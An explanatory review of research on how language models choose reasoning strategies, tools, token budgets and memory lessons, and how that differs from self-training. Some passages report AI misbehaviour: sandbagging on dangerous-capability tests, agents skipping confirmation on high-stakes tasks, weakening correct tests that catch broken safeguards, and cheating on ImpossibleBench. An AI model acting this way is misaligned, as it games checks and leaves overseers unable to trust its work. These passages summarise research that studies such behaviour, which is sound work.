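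The controller was trained by reinforcement learning on 7,500 math problems, with eight traces per problem. The reward was −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. A correct answer also earned a bonus of up to 0.5, depending on how short its trace was compared with the other correct traces for the same problem. For example, correct traces of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would earn totals of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Wrong answers earned no bonus for being short, so the controller had no direct incentive to sacrifice accuracy by stopping early.

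On three math tests and one science test, the controller raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reasoner it had trained with from 53.3% to 59.0%, with 47% fewer tokens. It also worked with models it had not trained with. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% fewer tokens. A 32-billion-parameter reasoner used 46% fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 62.3% without the controller). When the controller and the reasoner shared a graphics processor, the total time per problem fell by an average of 57%, including the time to run the controller.

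The savings in tokens are more consistent than the gains in accuracy. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner improved from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. When Wen and colleagues retrained the controller with a slightly larger reward for right answers, it did as well or slightly better on four other tests, but its AIME score fell to 40.7%.

Choosing these actions well seems to require training. Wen and colleagues also tested five general-purpose models as controllers, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen-3.8-Max, without training them for the task. On AMC, another math competition, the reasoner scored 73.5% on its own but between 48.8% and 68.7% with these controllers. Several of them often chose to speed up the reasoner on difficult problems. The small controller did the same before training, choosing "fast think" 87% of the time on the hardest problems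 in one math test. After training, it chose "continue" 77% of the time.

But a simpler policy might work nearly as well. The trained controller usually doesn't intervene, so much of its advantage over the untrained ones could come from intervening less often rather than from choosing the right moments. On the science test, four of the five untrained controllers also raised accuracy, from 32.8% to between 38.0% and 40.4%, compared with 42.4% for the trained one, so most of the gain there may come simply from shortening the reasoning. A controller that picked actions at random, in the same proportions as the trained one, would separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include one.

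One version adds a fifth action, telling the reasoner to check its work. It was less accurate on all five tests and saved fewer tokens than the four-action version. This fits the earlier finding that most checks by reasoning models leave the answer unchanged.

With MetaCtrl, the controller, rather than the reasoner, rates the work and decides how long to continue, although the reasoner can still respond poorly to the added sentences. The controller's options are also limited. If the reasoner were multiplying two large numbers digit by digit, the controller could prompt it to hurry or finish, but not to write code instead.

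## Choosing between different methods of solving a problem

A model can answer from memory or search the web, reason in words or write code, think briefly or at length, and answer a question or pass it to someone else. To choose well between these methods, it needs a rough estimate of how well each would work on the problem.

### Picking an approach from a list

Oh built a system in which the model makes this choice because its prompts tell it to. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first describes a problem and rates its difficulty between 0 and 1 without solving it. It then picks one of 20 listed approaches. Before it starts on the solution, the harness sets a limit on its length:

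token limit = 400 + 400 × difficulty

A problem rated 0.5 therefore gets 600 tokens. Harder problems also get a slightly higher sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied. The model then scores its solution on four criteria, such as whether the calculations are consistent and whether it answers the question. If the average is at least 0.85, the harness accepts the solution. Otherwise the model rates the difficulty again given the low scores, reviews what it tried and why that fell short, and chooses again. After three cycles, the harness returns the solution with the highest average score.

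Oh tested the system on 659 school math problems from GSM8K and compared it with two other methods that used the same model. In Self-Verification, the model generates three solutions, checks them by hiding facts in the problem and trying to recover them from the answer, and takes a vote. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its solution up to three times.

| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy | Time per problem | Average attempts |
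|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 442 | 67.1% | 7.5 s | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 451 | 68.4% | 7.0 s | 2.0 |
| Choosing from the list | 497 | 75.4% | 9.6 s | 1.3 |

The lead of 46 problems over Self-Refine is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although Oh did not repeat the runs. Longer solutions can't explain it either, because the other two methods always had 800 tokens per solution, the most the new system ever allows.

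The system solved about 70% of the problems in its first cycle, so it made no second choice on most of them. Oh concludes that assessing a problem before solving it leads to better first solutions, and cites Luo and colleagues, who found that models do nearly 20% worse and rarely recover when they begin with a poor line of reasoning.

But the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of approach contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the results with those from using the best single approach on every problem, and with those from using the best of the 20 approaches on each problem. The list itself may also have helped, because it gave Llama a summary of the skills needed for this set of problems, which the other two methods did not provide. Didolkar and colleagues had compiled the list by having GPT-4, a much stronger model, label GSM8K problems with the skills they require.

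The list also has no information about which approaches Llama is good at, although the system is based on a theory by Oh and Gobet that requires such self-knowledge.

All 20 approaches are ways of working through a problem in text. Oh mentions an earlier method, HybridMind, whose options differ more. Its selector chooses between ordinary language, symbolic reasoning and a mixture of the two. Unlike Oh's system, HybridMind doesn't check whether the chosen method worked.

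### Deciding when to call a tool

What a choice contributes is easier to see when there are only two options. In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an outside probe to help decide whether a model should call a tool. The model begins its reply with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether it needs one. The probe scores the model's activations at that first word, and a program uses the reply, the score and two thresholds fitted on separate examples to decide.

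To build the probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations under pairs of instructions, one asking for strong awareness of its own limits and the other for weak awareness. The probe measures where an activation falls along the main direction in which the two sets of activations differ.

The method was tested on Metatool, a set of 1,040 user requests, by measuring how often its decision matched a label stating whether the request needs a tool. One comparison method used the model's own yes-or-no answer as the decision. Another compared the probability of "Yes" with a fitted threshold. A short prompt contained only the instruction and the request, while a long one also explained why a model might need tools and gave five examples.

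| Model and prompt | Model's own reply | Threshold on "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, short | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, long | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, short | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 84.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B after training, short | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The probe's largest gain was 15.7 percentage points, for the smaller model with the short prompt. For the larger model, the long prompt alone helped more than the probe did, and adding the probe to it gained less than one more point. Training the smaller model on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4-turbo had a similar effect. Better instructions or training can therefore produce much of the same improvement as the probe, and neither has to involve self-assessment.

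The labels also make it hard to tell whether the probe detects self-assessment, because they describe the request rather than the model. In a second set of tests, about when to search for information, the questions that needed a search came from recent news, and those that didn't were about common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun. A model can learn that questions about recent news need a search without any self-assessment.

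A high share of correct decisions doesn't guarantee more right answers, either. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B made 1,666 wrong decisions out of 4,000 about whether to use a calculator, but in only 140 of those did it fail to use the calculator on a problem it couldn't reliably solve alone. If it had never used the calculator, it would have made only 578 wrong decisions, but all of them would have been on problems where it needed help. If it had always used the calculator, it would have made 3,422 wrong decisions, all on problems it could reliably solve alone.

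Researchers comparing policies like these need to measure both accuracy and the cost of tool calls. Sun and colleagues did so for their own probe, which avoided many calls with a small loss of accuracy. Whether that is better than always calling the tool depends on how much each call costs. Ackerman's Delegate Game compares models with two fixed policies, and only one model beat both.

### Choosing how long to think

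A model can also choose between a short answer and a long chain of reasoning. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) describes two methods that set a limit in advance. TALE prompts the model to estimate how many tokens a problem needs, while SelfBudgeter trains it to state a budget before it reasons. Pangu Embedded, a system described by Liu and colleagues, is also trained and has a fast mode and a slow one. De Sabbata and colleagues apply rational metareasoning to the same choice, using a training method that rewards useful reasoning and penalizes its length. The trained models choose while their weights are fixed, but they learned to do so through earlier changes to those weights.

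A fair test of any of these methods would compare it with dividing the same total compute equally among the problems. A perfect method would give each problem the smallest compute budget that solves it, and none to problems that no budget would solve.

Wen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a good choice before the reasoning starts, because a question gives limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need. Their trained controller therefore decides while the model is reasoning. Models may also be poor at estimating how much they write. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 could not determine how long its own reasoning traces were. In another study, however, the activations of smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reliably indicated how far through a trace the models were.

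### Dividing a budget among several problems

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's own experiment resembles a timed exam. They first had each model attempt every problem once, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then showed the model about 30 of these problems together and gave it a budget, usually half the tokens it had used on them. The model had to state which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. It never carried out the plan. The researchers calculated from the recorded attempts what the plan would have achieved, and scored it as follows:

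efficiency = (plan − random) / (perfect − random)

Here "plan" is the number of problems the model solves by following the plan. "Random" is the average number it solves when it attempts problems in random order until the budget runs out. "Perfect" is the most it could solve if the plan were made knowing the result of every attempt and how much of the budget each would use.

They scored each plan in two ways. With advisory allocations, each attempt uses as many tokens as it originally did, whatever the plan allowed. With binding allocations, an attempt counts only if the plan gave it at least as many tokens as it originally used, and the whole allocation comes out of the budget whether or not the attempt counts.

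Suppose a model has solved three problems, using 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and now has a budget of 5,000 tokens. A perfect plan solves the first two, and a random order solves 1.33 problems on average. If the model picks the first two and allocates 1,900 tokens to the first and 3,100 to the second, its efficiency is 1 when the allocations are advisory. When they are binding, the first attempt falls 100 tokens short, so only the second problem counts as solved and the efficiency is −0.5.

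The researchers tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on competition math, graduate-level science, programming and expert academic questions. Average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations, meaning that the models' choices about what to attempt first achieved only a tenth of the improvement over a random order that perfect knowledge would have allowed. With binding allocations, average efficiency was −0.60. Extended reasoning generally made models more accurate but did not consistently improve their plans.

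The models' token estimates were worse than having no estimates. Keeping each plan's problems and their order but dividing the token budget equally among them recovered 57% of the gap between the two scores. Giving each problem 20% more tokens than its recorded use recovered 89%. The models also did badly on sets containing only problems they had already solved, where there was no risk of wasting tokens on something too hard. Efficiency with binding allocations was negative in 66 of 71 such sets.

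However, the binding rule counts a near miss as a complete failure, and it takes the required number of tokens from a single attempt, which might have been longer or shorter on another run. The scoring also doesn't account for the possibility that a model working under a real limit might shorten its reasoning to fit. The −0.60 is therefore better evidence that models predict their token use badly than that they would waste a real budget. The advisory score is also low, though it doesn't depend on those predictions in the same way.

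A good plan also leaves out questions that have no answer. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed such questions into the science set and tested the same ten models with and without extended reasoning. On average, the models left out 47% of the unanswerable questions with extended reasoning and 26% without it. However, AbstentionBench, the collection that supplied these questions, had found that training models to reason made them about 24% less likely to decline to answer. The two results may be compatible, because one compares two modes of the same model and the other compares models before and after training. The newer test also presents many questions at once, which may make the unanswerable ones easier to spot.

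### Changing strategy when the constraints change

A model might use a sensible strategy out of habit, so a stronger test is to change the constraints and see whether it adapts. Liu and colleagues cite a definition of "meta-reflection" based on this idea. It comes from the philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026), who argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system needs this capacity to be responsible for its actions.

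The test requires only a record of what the system chose and how well it did. Fleig-Goldstein considers this an advantage, because researchers have not found a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its activations. Probes trained to detect whether a model considers a statement true can fail when the statement is negated.

In the earlier example of puzzles and calculations, a model should use code when its chance of success in words is below 64%. Raising the penalty for using code lowers that threshold to 46%. To pass, a model would switch from code to words mainly on problems where its chance of success in words is between 46% and 64%. If it used code less often on every kind of problem, it might just be reacting to a prompt that mentions the penalty.

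Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's experiment offers some evidence from a version in which the budget equalled all the tokens the model had originally used. With advisory allocations, a plan that listed every problem in any order would have been perfect. The models' plans still missed 29% of the problems they could solve, which can only be because the plans left those problems out. The models didn't know how many tokens each problem would take, so they may have thought the budget too small or some of the problems too hard. But they rationed effort unnecessarily, and the fixed rule "attempt everything" would have beaten them.

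When allocations were binding, raising the budget from half to full made little difference. The models still missed 82% of what a perfect plan would have solved, down from 88%.

### Testing whether the choice causes the gain

Oh's system might have solved the extra 46 problems without any useful self-assessment. Its prompts make the model study each problem and connect it to a skill on GPT-4's list before solving it, which might help whichever approach the model picks. The results for Llama-3-70B's tool decisions show that a longer prompt can have as large an effect as a probe.

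A shuffled-signal control can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers run the system as usual and record its signal for each problem, such as a confidence score or a difficulty rating. They then run it again with the signals shuffled randomly among the problems. The instructions, the list of methods and the overall mix of signals stay the same, but the signals no longer match the problems. If accuracy doesn't fall, the gain didn't come from matching signals to problems. Cao and colleagues used random retries as a similar control for deciding when to try again.

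In the example with 60 puzzles and 40 calculations, a signal that is right 75% of the time leads the model to reason in words on 55 problems and write code on 45. It solves 72.5 on average. With shuffled signals, it uses each method equally often but on the wrong problems more of the time, and solves 62.9. Now suppose that a longer prompt adds five right answers whichever method the model uses:

| Version | Problems solved (of 100) |
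|---|---|
| Always code, ordinary prompt | 64.0 |
| Always code, longer prompt | 69.0 |
| Shuffled signal, longer prompt | 67.9 |
| Real signal, longer prompt | 77.5 |

Using the signal solves 8.5 more problems than the best single method with the same prompt. The 13.5-problem difference between the first and last rows overstates the signal's effect.

A weak signal can beat its own shuffled version and still do worse than the best single method, so the shuffled control can't replace the comparison with that method. With the ordinary prompt and a signal that is right 52% of the time, the model would solve 63.8 problems, compared with 63.0 after the signal is shuffled and 64 if the model wrote code every time.

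Two signals in Oh's system could be shuffled between problems. Shuffling the difficulty ratings that the harness uses would test whether it matters which problems get more tokens and a higher temperature. Shuffling the chosen approaches would test whether matching an approach to a problem matters. An approach meant for another kind of problem could mislead the model and make the real choices look better than they are, so the second test also needs a version in which the model uses one general approach throughout. With 659 problems, a drop of about five percentage points would be two standard errors, so Oh's original sample is large enough to show whether most of the seven-point gain depends on matching approaches to problems.

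Where possible, the researchers should swap only the numbers that the harness acts on, not the text in the model's prompt. If the prompt shows a difficulty rating of 0.9 beside an easy sum, the model may do worse just because the prompt is confusing.

Even a clear fall in accuracy would not prove that the model assessed itself, because the confidence scores might only identify the kind of problem. Researchers could test this by shuffling the scores among the puzzles and, separately, among the calculations. The scores would still distinguish the two kinds, so any fall in accuracy would have to come from losing more specific information. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) uses a related method to study repeated mistakes. It measures how often a second attempt fails in the same way as the first, then compares this with the rate expected if failures were drawn at random from those seen on the same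 task with the same prompting strategy.

Researchers could also replace a model's scores with scores that another model of similar ability gave the same problems. If the first model chose just as well with the borrowed scores, the scores would describe the problems rather than the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that models predicted their own successes somewhat better than they predicted another model's, so the first model might choose slightly worse with borrowed scores.

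## Adjusting choices after success and failure

If a model gets a multiplication wrong and the user tells it so, the mistake and the correction both stay in the context. When the user asks for another multiplication, the model's weights are the same, but it may be more likely to call Python because of that record. Researchers call this in-context learning. A new conversation starts without the record, so the model is as likely to multiply without Python as it was at first.

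A model can learn from a record of its outcomes how far to trust its own confidence, or which kinds of problem it tends to fail. Learning how far to trust its confidence takes less evidence. If a model's 90% ratings were accurate, it would fail four or more problems in only about one of every 200 sets of eight, so four failures in eight are a strong sign of overconfidence. But they give little evidence about whether the model is worse at, for example, handling dates than sorting lists.

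### Nine contracts in a row

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models use such a record. First, without giving any feedback, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to read 1,140 Python tasks and estimate their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The models then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved a task before giving its estimate.

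Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, even though the prompt warned that failure would have serious consequences. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to tell these tasks apart better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 if it accepted and its code passed the tests, and lost $1 if the code failed. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context. The researchers ran 512 trials, one for each possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks were solvable overall. A model would break even on average by accepting or declining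 every offer, while a model with perfect foresight would average $0.50 per offer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept fewer contracts, taking about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its stated confidence fell only somewhat. GPT-4.1 barely changed its confidence or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the later Claude Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

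### A better threshold on the same signal

A model can earn more without getting better at telling which tasks it can solve. Imagine one that accepts any contract it rates at 70% or higher. After some failures, it lowers all its ratings by 15 percentage points:

| Rating at first | Rating after failures | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 65% | 15 | 20 |
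| 70% | 55% | 5 | 20 |

At first, the model accepts all 100 contracts and breaks even. Afterwards, it accepts only the 40 in the top row and makes $20. Its average prediction has fallen from 81.5% to 66.5%, which is still too high, and its AUROC remains 0.74 because it ranks the contracts in the same order. It could have achieved the same effect by keeping its original ratings and raising the threshold to 85%. The model can't earn more than $20 from these ratings at any threshold, whereas it would earn $50 with perfect discrimination.

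Barkan and colleagues found that the models followed confidence thresholds when deciding whether to accept contracts. They grouped decisions by how much profit a model had made so far and, for each group, found the confidence level that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all the decisions fit these thresholds. The models seem to connect confidence to action better than in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where reasoning length followed no common pattern. But the contract prompt asked for a confidence percentage and then a decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy to base one on the other.

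The researchers went on to calculate how much each model seemed to value money. At its threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if p is the threshold, w the current profit and u(w) the value the model places on it:

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

A model with a threshold of 0.8 gives a dollar gained only a quarter of the weight of a dollar lost. All the models were risk averse by this measure. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates, and that the models lost money because those estimates were too high.

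The evidence for rationality comes almost entirely from the thresholds. Any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 produce values that rise with profit, so calculating those values doesn't test rationality separately. A high threshold also doesn't necessarily indicate risk aversion. A model that only maximized average profit would also decline many contracts it rated above 50% if it had adjusted for the fact that half of its "80%" contracts failed.

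The prompt helped the models adjust through instructions to remember their failures, treat them as a sign of overconfidence and be more careful in future. These instructions were there from the first offer, so they can't by themselves explain why the models accepted fewer contracts later. But the models also received a reminder to reflect after every contract, which may have contributed. Comparing trials that began with failures to trials that began with successes would help separate the effect of the outcomes from that of the reminders.

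Choosing well in this experiment also required little self-knowledge. To make half the contracts solvable for every model, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with some replacements for two models released later. They left out the other 676 tasks, which some models could solve and others could not. A model could therefore have chosen well with only a general sense of which tasks are hard.

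The models also got no feedback on the contracts they declined, so those contracts could not show whether a model had become too cautious. Similarly, a model that always uses Python gets no evidence about which products it could have calculated on its own.

A harness could set the threshold more precisely if it kept a longer record. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate observed over eight accepted contracts is typically off by about 18 percentage points. Over 100 problems, the number Cao and colleagues used to fit their classifier, the typical error is 5 points.

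### Progress without a verdict

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models new information during a task but didn't tell them whether they were succeeding. The models worked on 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software issues that require changes to existing code. They could use up to 70 tool calls per problem, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually solving it. The researchers tested ten models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

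All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked on each problem, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with it. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

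The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. As they worked, their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on problems they failed to solve. Failed attempts also involve reading files and making edits, and the models may have treated these steps as signs of progress. But several Sonnet models discriminated much better when they reflected on the code they had submitted.

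The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to later models. Barkan and colleagues recommend repeating such tests, partly because better self-knowledge could make a harmful agent more effective. An agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid actions that are likely to fail and expose it. To deliberately score exactly 50% on a test of dangerous abilities, a model would have to know which questions it could answer, and an overconfident model would score too low.

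### When models can test themselves

A model with tools can test its own abilities without waiting for outside feedback. For a post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) gave recent models free access to the web and to code so that they could do this. The models barely changed their estimates of their abilities. Most of the changes came from models that found out when their training data ended and concluded that they must be a model released after that date, so they inferred their abilities from their probable identity rather than from their performance. Variengien labels the findings "Quick experimental results", so they are only suggestive.

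These models tended to underestimate themselves, unlike those in the contract experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could rate its general ability low and still expect to solve most individual tasks. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments may depend more on training text about earlier AI systems than on the models' own behavior. If so, a harness may help a model more by putting its actual results in the context than by prompting it to examine itself.

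### Carrying lessons into a new session

A lesson can outlast the conversation only if a program stores it as text and inserts it into a later context. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) tests agents with and without memory using the same instructions. The only difference is that the program gives the agents with memory a block of entries from past experience when a task starts.

In Reflexion, an early example that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes notes after an attempt on what to improve and reads them before trying again. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two later methods that also aim to help with new tasks. ExpeL extracts general lessons from both successes and failures, while Agent Workflow Memory turns past work into reusable procedures. According to *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*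 (2025), Agent Workflow Memory summarizes only successful attempts, so it can't record what to avoid.

Collections of notes are hard to maintain as they grow, because entries go out of date, repeat each other or conflict. *Metis* (2026) sorts its notes into facts about the environment, pitfalls and plans, and marks whether each one is still valid. *AdaMEM* (2026) has the model write a new strategy for each situation from relevant past attempts, each labeled "success" or "failure". If the evidence is weak or conflicting, the model should note this in the strategy.

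Many such notes describe the task. For example, "This shop's search ignores color" would help any model. Other notes, such as "I drop carries in long multiplications", record a model's assessment of its own ability and might mislead a different model. Both kinds can change which strategy the model chooses.

The benefit also seems to depend on which model uses the notes. Anthropic reports that letting its models keep files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire* improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. This is a developer's claim about its own product and is based on one game.

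### Playbooks that help and playbooks that harm

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often self-written lessons help in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*. They studied two systems that build a playbook, a collection of lessons the model writes after tasks and reads before later ones. The first, ACE, adds lessons and never removes any. It learns how each task turned out and records whether each lesson the model used was helpful or harmful. The second, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites the whole playbook after each batch of tasks and judges for itself which attempts succeeded.

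The tests used three open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: operating apps through code, shopping online and doing chores in a text-based household. One ACE playbook raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on household tasks from 74.9% to 97.5%, while another lowered the same model's score on app tasks by 69.6 points. ACE produced a first playbook for each of eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback. Five of these playbooks improved performance, four worsened it and two made little difference.

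Even the order of the training tasks could matter. In one combination, the model scored 78.4 without a playbook. ACE built three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders, and the model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with them. Chance also played a part, because the model's sampling differed between runs.

One harmful lesson told the model always to supply a concrete, non-empty answer when it marked a task as complete, though many of the app tasks don't call for an answer. With rules like this in its prompt, the model supplied an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that didn't need one, compared with 37.5% without them. ACE labeled the lesson helpful 123 times and never harmful.

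ACE made this mistake even though it had information on whether each task succeeded. Every task ended with the step the lesson described, so the lesson was involved in both successes and failures. A single result for a whole task doesn't show which lesson caused it. When Pham and colleagues gave ACE the result of each test of the finished task, it wrote no such rule.

True outcomes therefore don't guarantee a good playbook if the model still has to judge what caused them. Pham and colleagues ran both systems on eight combinations of model and benchmark. ACE saw the true results of its tasks, while Dynamic Cheatsheet never did. Scores averaged about 52 with ACE's playbooks, 61 with Dynamic Cheatsheet's, and 54 with no playbook. For the app tasks, these averages include only the runs in which ACE learned whether each task had passed but not the result of each test. Most of the difference between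 the systems came from one combination in which ACE did extremely badly, so the averages are not evidence that a model is better off without feedback.

### Measuring whether a lesson works

Pham and colleagues' alternative is to test lessons in a randomized experiment. Their program sorts each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons. For every attempt at a practice task, it includes or omits each block at random, then estimates:

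effect of a block = average success with it − average success without it

A statistical adjustment accounts for differences in task difficulty. Each attempt provides evidence about all eight blocks, and the program keeps the blocks that seem to help, up to a length limit. After shortening three playbooks this way, it tests the shortened versions, the originals and no playbook on fresh practice attempts, and uses whichever option scores best.

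The table shows average scores across both systems, in 19 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback.

| How the lessons are chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons the system itself judges most useful | 53.8 |
| Lessons chosen at random | 53.9 |
| Helpful blocks from one playbook | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| Full method | 66.9 |

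The systems' own judgement was no better than choosing lessons at random. For ACE, the labels correlated only weakly with the measured effects of the blocks (rank correlation 0.21).

A simpler method, which builds three playbooks and uses the best of them or none, achieves nearly all of the full method's gain. Measuring separate blocks adds only half a point on average, but it adds more when playbooks grow long. In another test, ACE's playbooks grew for up to ten passes through the training tasks, and the full method scored 3.1 points higher than the simpler one. Both methods need practice tasks that resemble the real ones and have known outcomes, and both use an outside program rather than the model to decide which lessons to keep.

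A lesson can also help in the setting where the model learned it but cause harm elsewhere. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) compare six frontier models with and without memories of harmless earlier sessions. In some of those sessions, a user asked the model not to seek confirmation during minor coding chores. Models with that memory then skipped confirmation and checking on simulated high-stakes tasks. In other sessions, the model properly updated outdated tests. Its notes later led it to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards.

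According to Liang and colleagues, the problem can arise when a model writes a note that is too general or applies a suitably limited note too widely. The notes about repairing tests also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The increase was larger for the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models. Randomized practice might not catch such a lesson, because weakening the tests would raise the measured success rate if a program counted passing tests as success.

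## How choosing a strategy differs from self-training and self-modification

A playbook can change what a model does for months, as training can, but only while a program keeps putting it in the context. To make the difference precise, we can write the model as a probability distribution:

p(y | x, c; θ)

This is the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to problem x in context c, where c is everything else the model reads, such as instructions, notes, earlier attempts and tool output. Choosing a strategy leaves θ unchanged and either changes c or picks among several responses the model has produced. Training changes θ, which can alter the model's responses to any problem in any context.

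A model that announces a strategy s partway through its response changes the context for the rest of it:

p(y | x, c; θ) = p(s | x, c; θ) × p(rest of y | x, c, s; θ)

In the multiplication example, s is the switch to code. Training could make this switch more likely by raising the first factor. The model would then use code for long multiplications without first noticing a mistake.

### What changes and how long it lasts

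| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Who makes the change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | The rest of one response, or which response the user gets | One problem, or as long as it stays in the context | The model or the harness | Choose again |
| Text memory | The context of later sessions | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Usually the model writes the note and a program inserts it | Delete the note |
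| Edited harness | The code that builds the context and picks among responses | Until the next edit | A developer, or an agent with permission to edit the code | Restore the old code |
| Trained outside controller, such as MetaCtrl | The controller's weights, but not θ | As long as the harness uses the controller | Researchers | Disconnect the controller |
| Test-time training | θ, or a small set of extra weights | Usually one task | A training program, using data from the task | Discard the temporary weights |
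| Self-training | θ | Every later use of the model | A training program, using data or rewards from the model | Restore a saved copy of the old weights |

A change is easier to undo if it is stored separately. Deleting one note leaves the other notes as they were. A weight update usually affects parameters that also serve other tasks, so it is hard to undo on its own. If a developer restores an older copy of the model instead, everything the model has learned since then is lost.

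Whether a system modifies itself is a separate question from whether it is selecting a strategy or being trained. A system modifies itself when it changes its own weights, code or standing instructions so that its later behavior differs. An agent that adds a rule to its own standing instructions therefore modifies itself without any training. A company that retrains a model on the model's own answers is using self-training, but the company decided to make the change, not the model.

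### Reaching answers outside the sample

A harness that picks from a fixed set of attempts can't do better than their oracle accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts include a right answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is zero, choosing cannot help. But p depends on the context, which the harness can change. The model in the multiplication example would almost never produce 4,448,449,556 by working through the digits, but it is very likely to give that answer once the interpreter's output is in its context. A failed test can also raise p by making the model less likely to repeat the mistake.

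Checking steps separately can also produce an answer that no complete attempt would contain. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds only 3% of the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 12% of the time. If a test can check each step, the harness can give the model up to four tries at each one. The model then solves the problem 72% of the time and generates at most 20 steps, the same number as in four complete attempts.

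Fixed weights don't set a fixed limit on what the whole system can solve. Even a weak model can give the right answer if the answer is in its context. The limit depends on what information the harness can get, how much computation it can use, and whether the model can use the results.

### One self-assessment, two uses

A model's self-assessment can help choose its current answer or select its training data. Huang, Block and colleagues study both uses in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward the responses that the model itself scores highest. Their main score is the probability the model gives to a whole response.

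Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, doesn't necessarily produce a model's most probable response. Suppose a model starts a response with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "First" and misses the 36% response. Sampling several complete responses and comparing their probabilities would probably find it.

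Huang and colleagues first used this score for selection. They sampled up to 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. For every model they tested, this beat greedy decoding on at least one task. But accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a reliable sign of a good response, while others gave higher probabilities to short responses that left out useful reasoning.

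They then used the same score for training. For each question in the MATH set, Phi3.5-Mini generated 50 responses, and a program kept the most probable. The researchers trained the model to produce these responses. Afterwards, its accuracy with a single sampled response was 19% higher, in relative terms, than with greedy decoding and the original weights. A gain of that size would raise accuracy from 40% to about 48%. On the easier GSM8K math problems, the relative gain was less than 2%. These figures come from the best version saved during training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

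Training does the extra computation once, in advance, instead of repeating it for each later question. Generating 50 responses to each of 10,000 training questions produces 500,000 responses. If the model then needs one response per question instead of 50, it saves 49 responses each time and makes up for the initial 500,000 after about 10,200 questions, not counting the computation for the weight updates.

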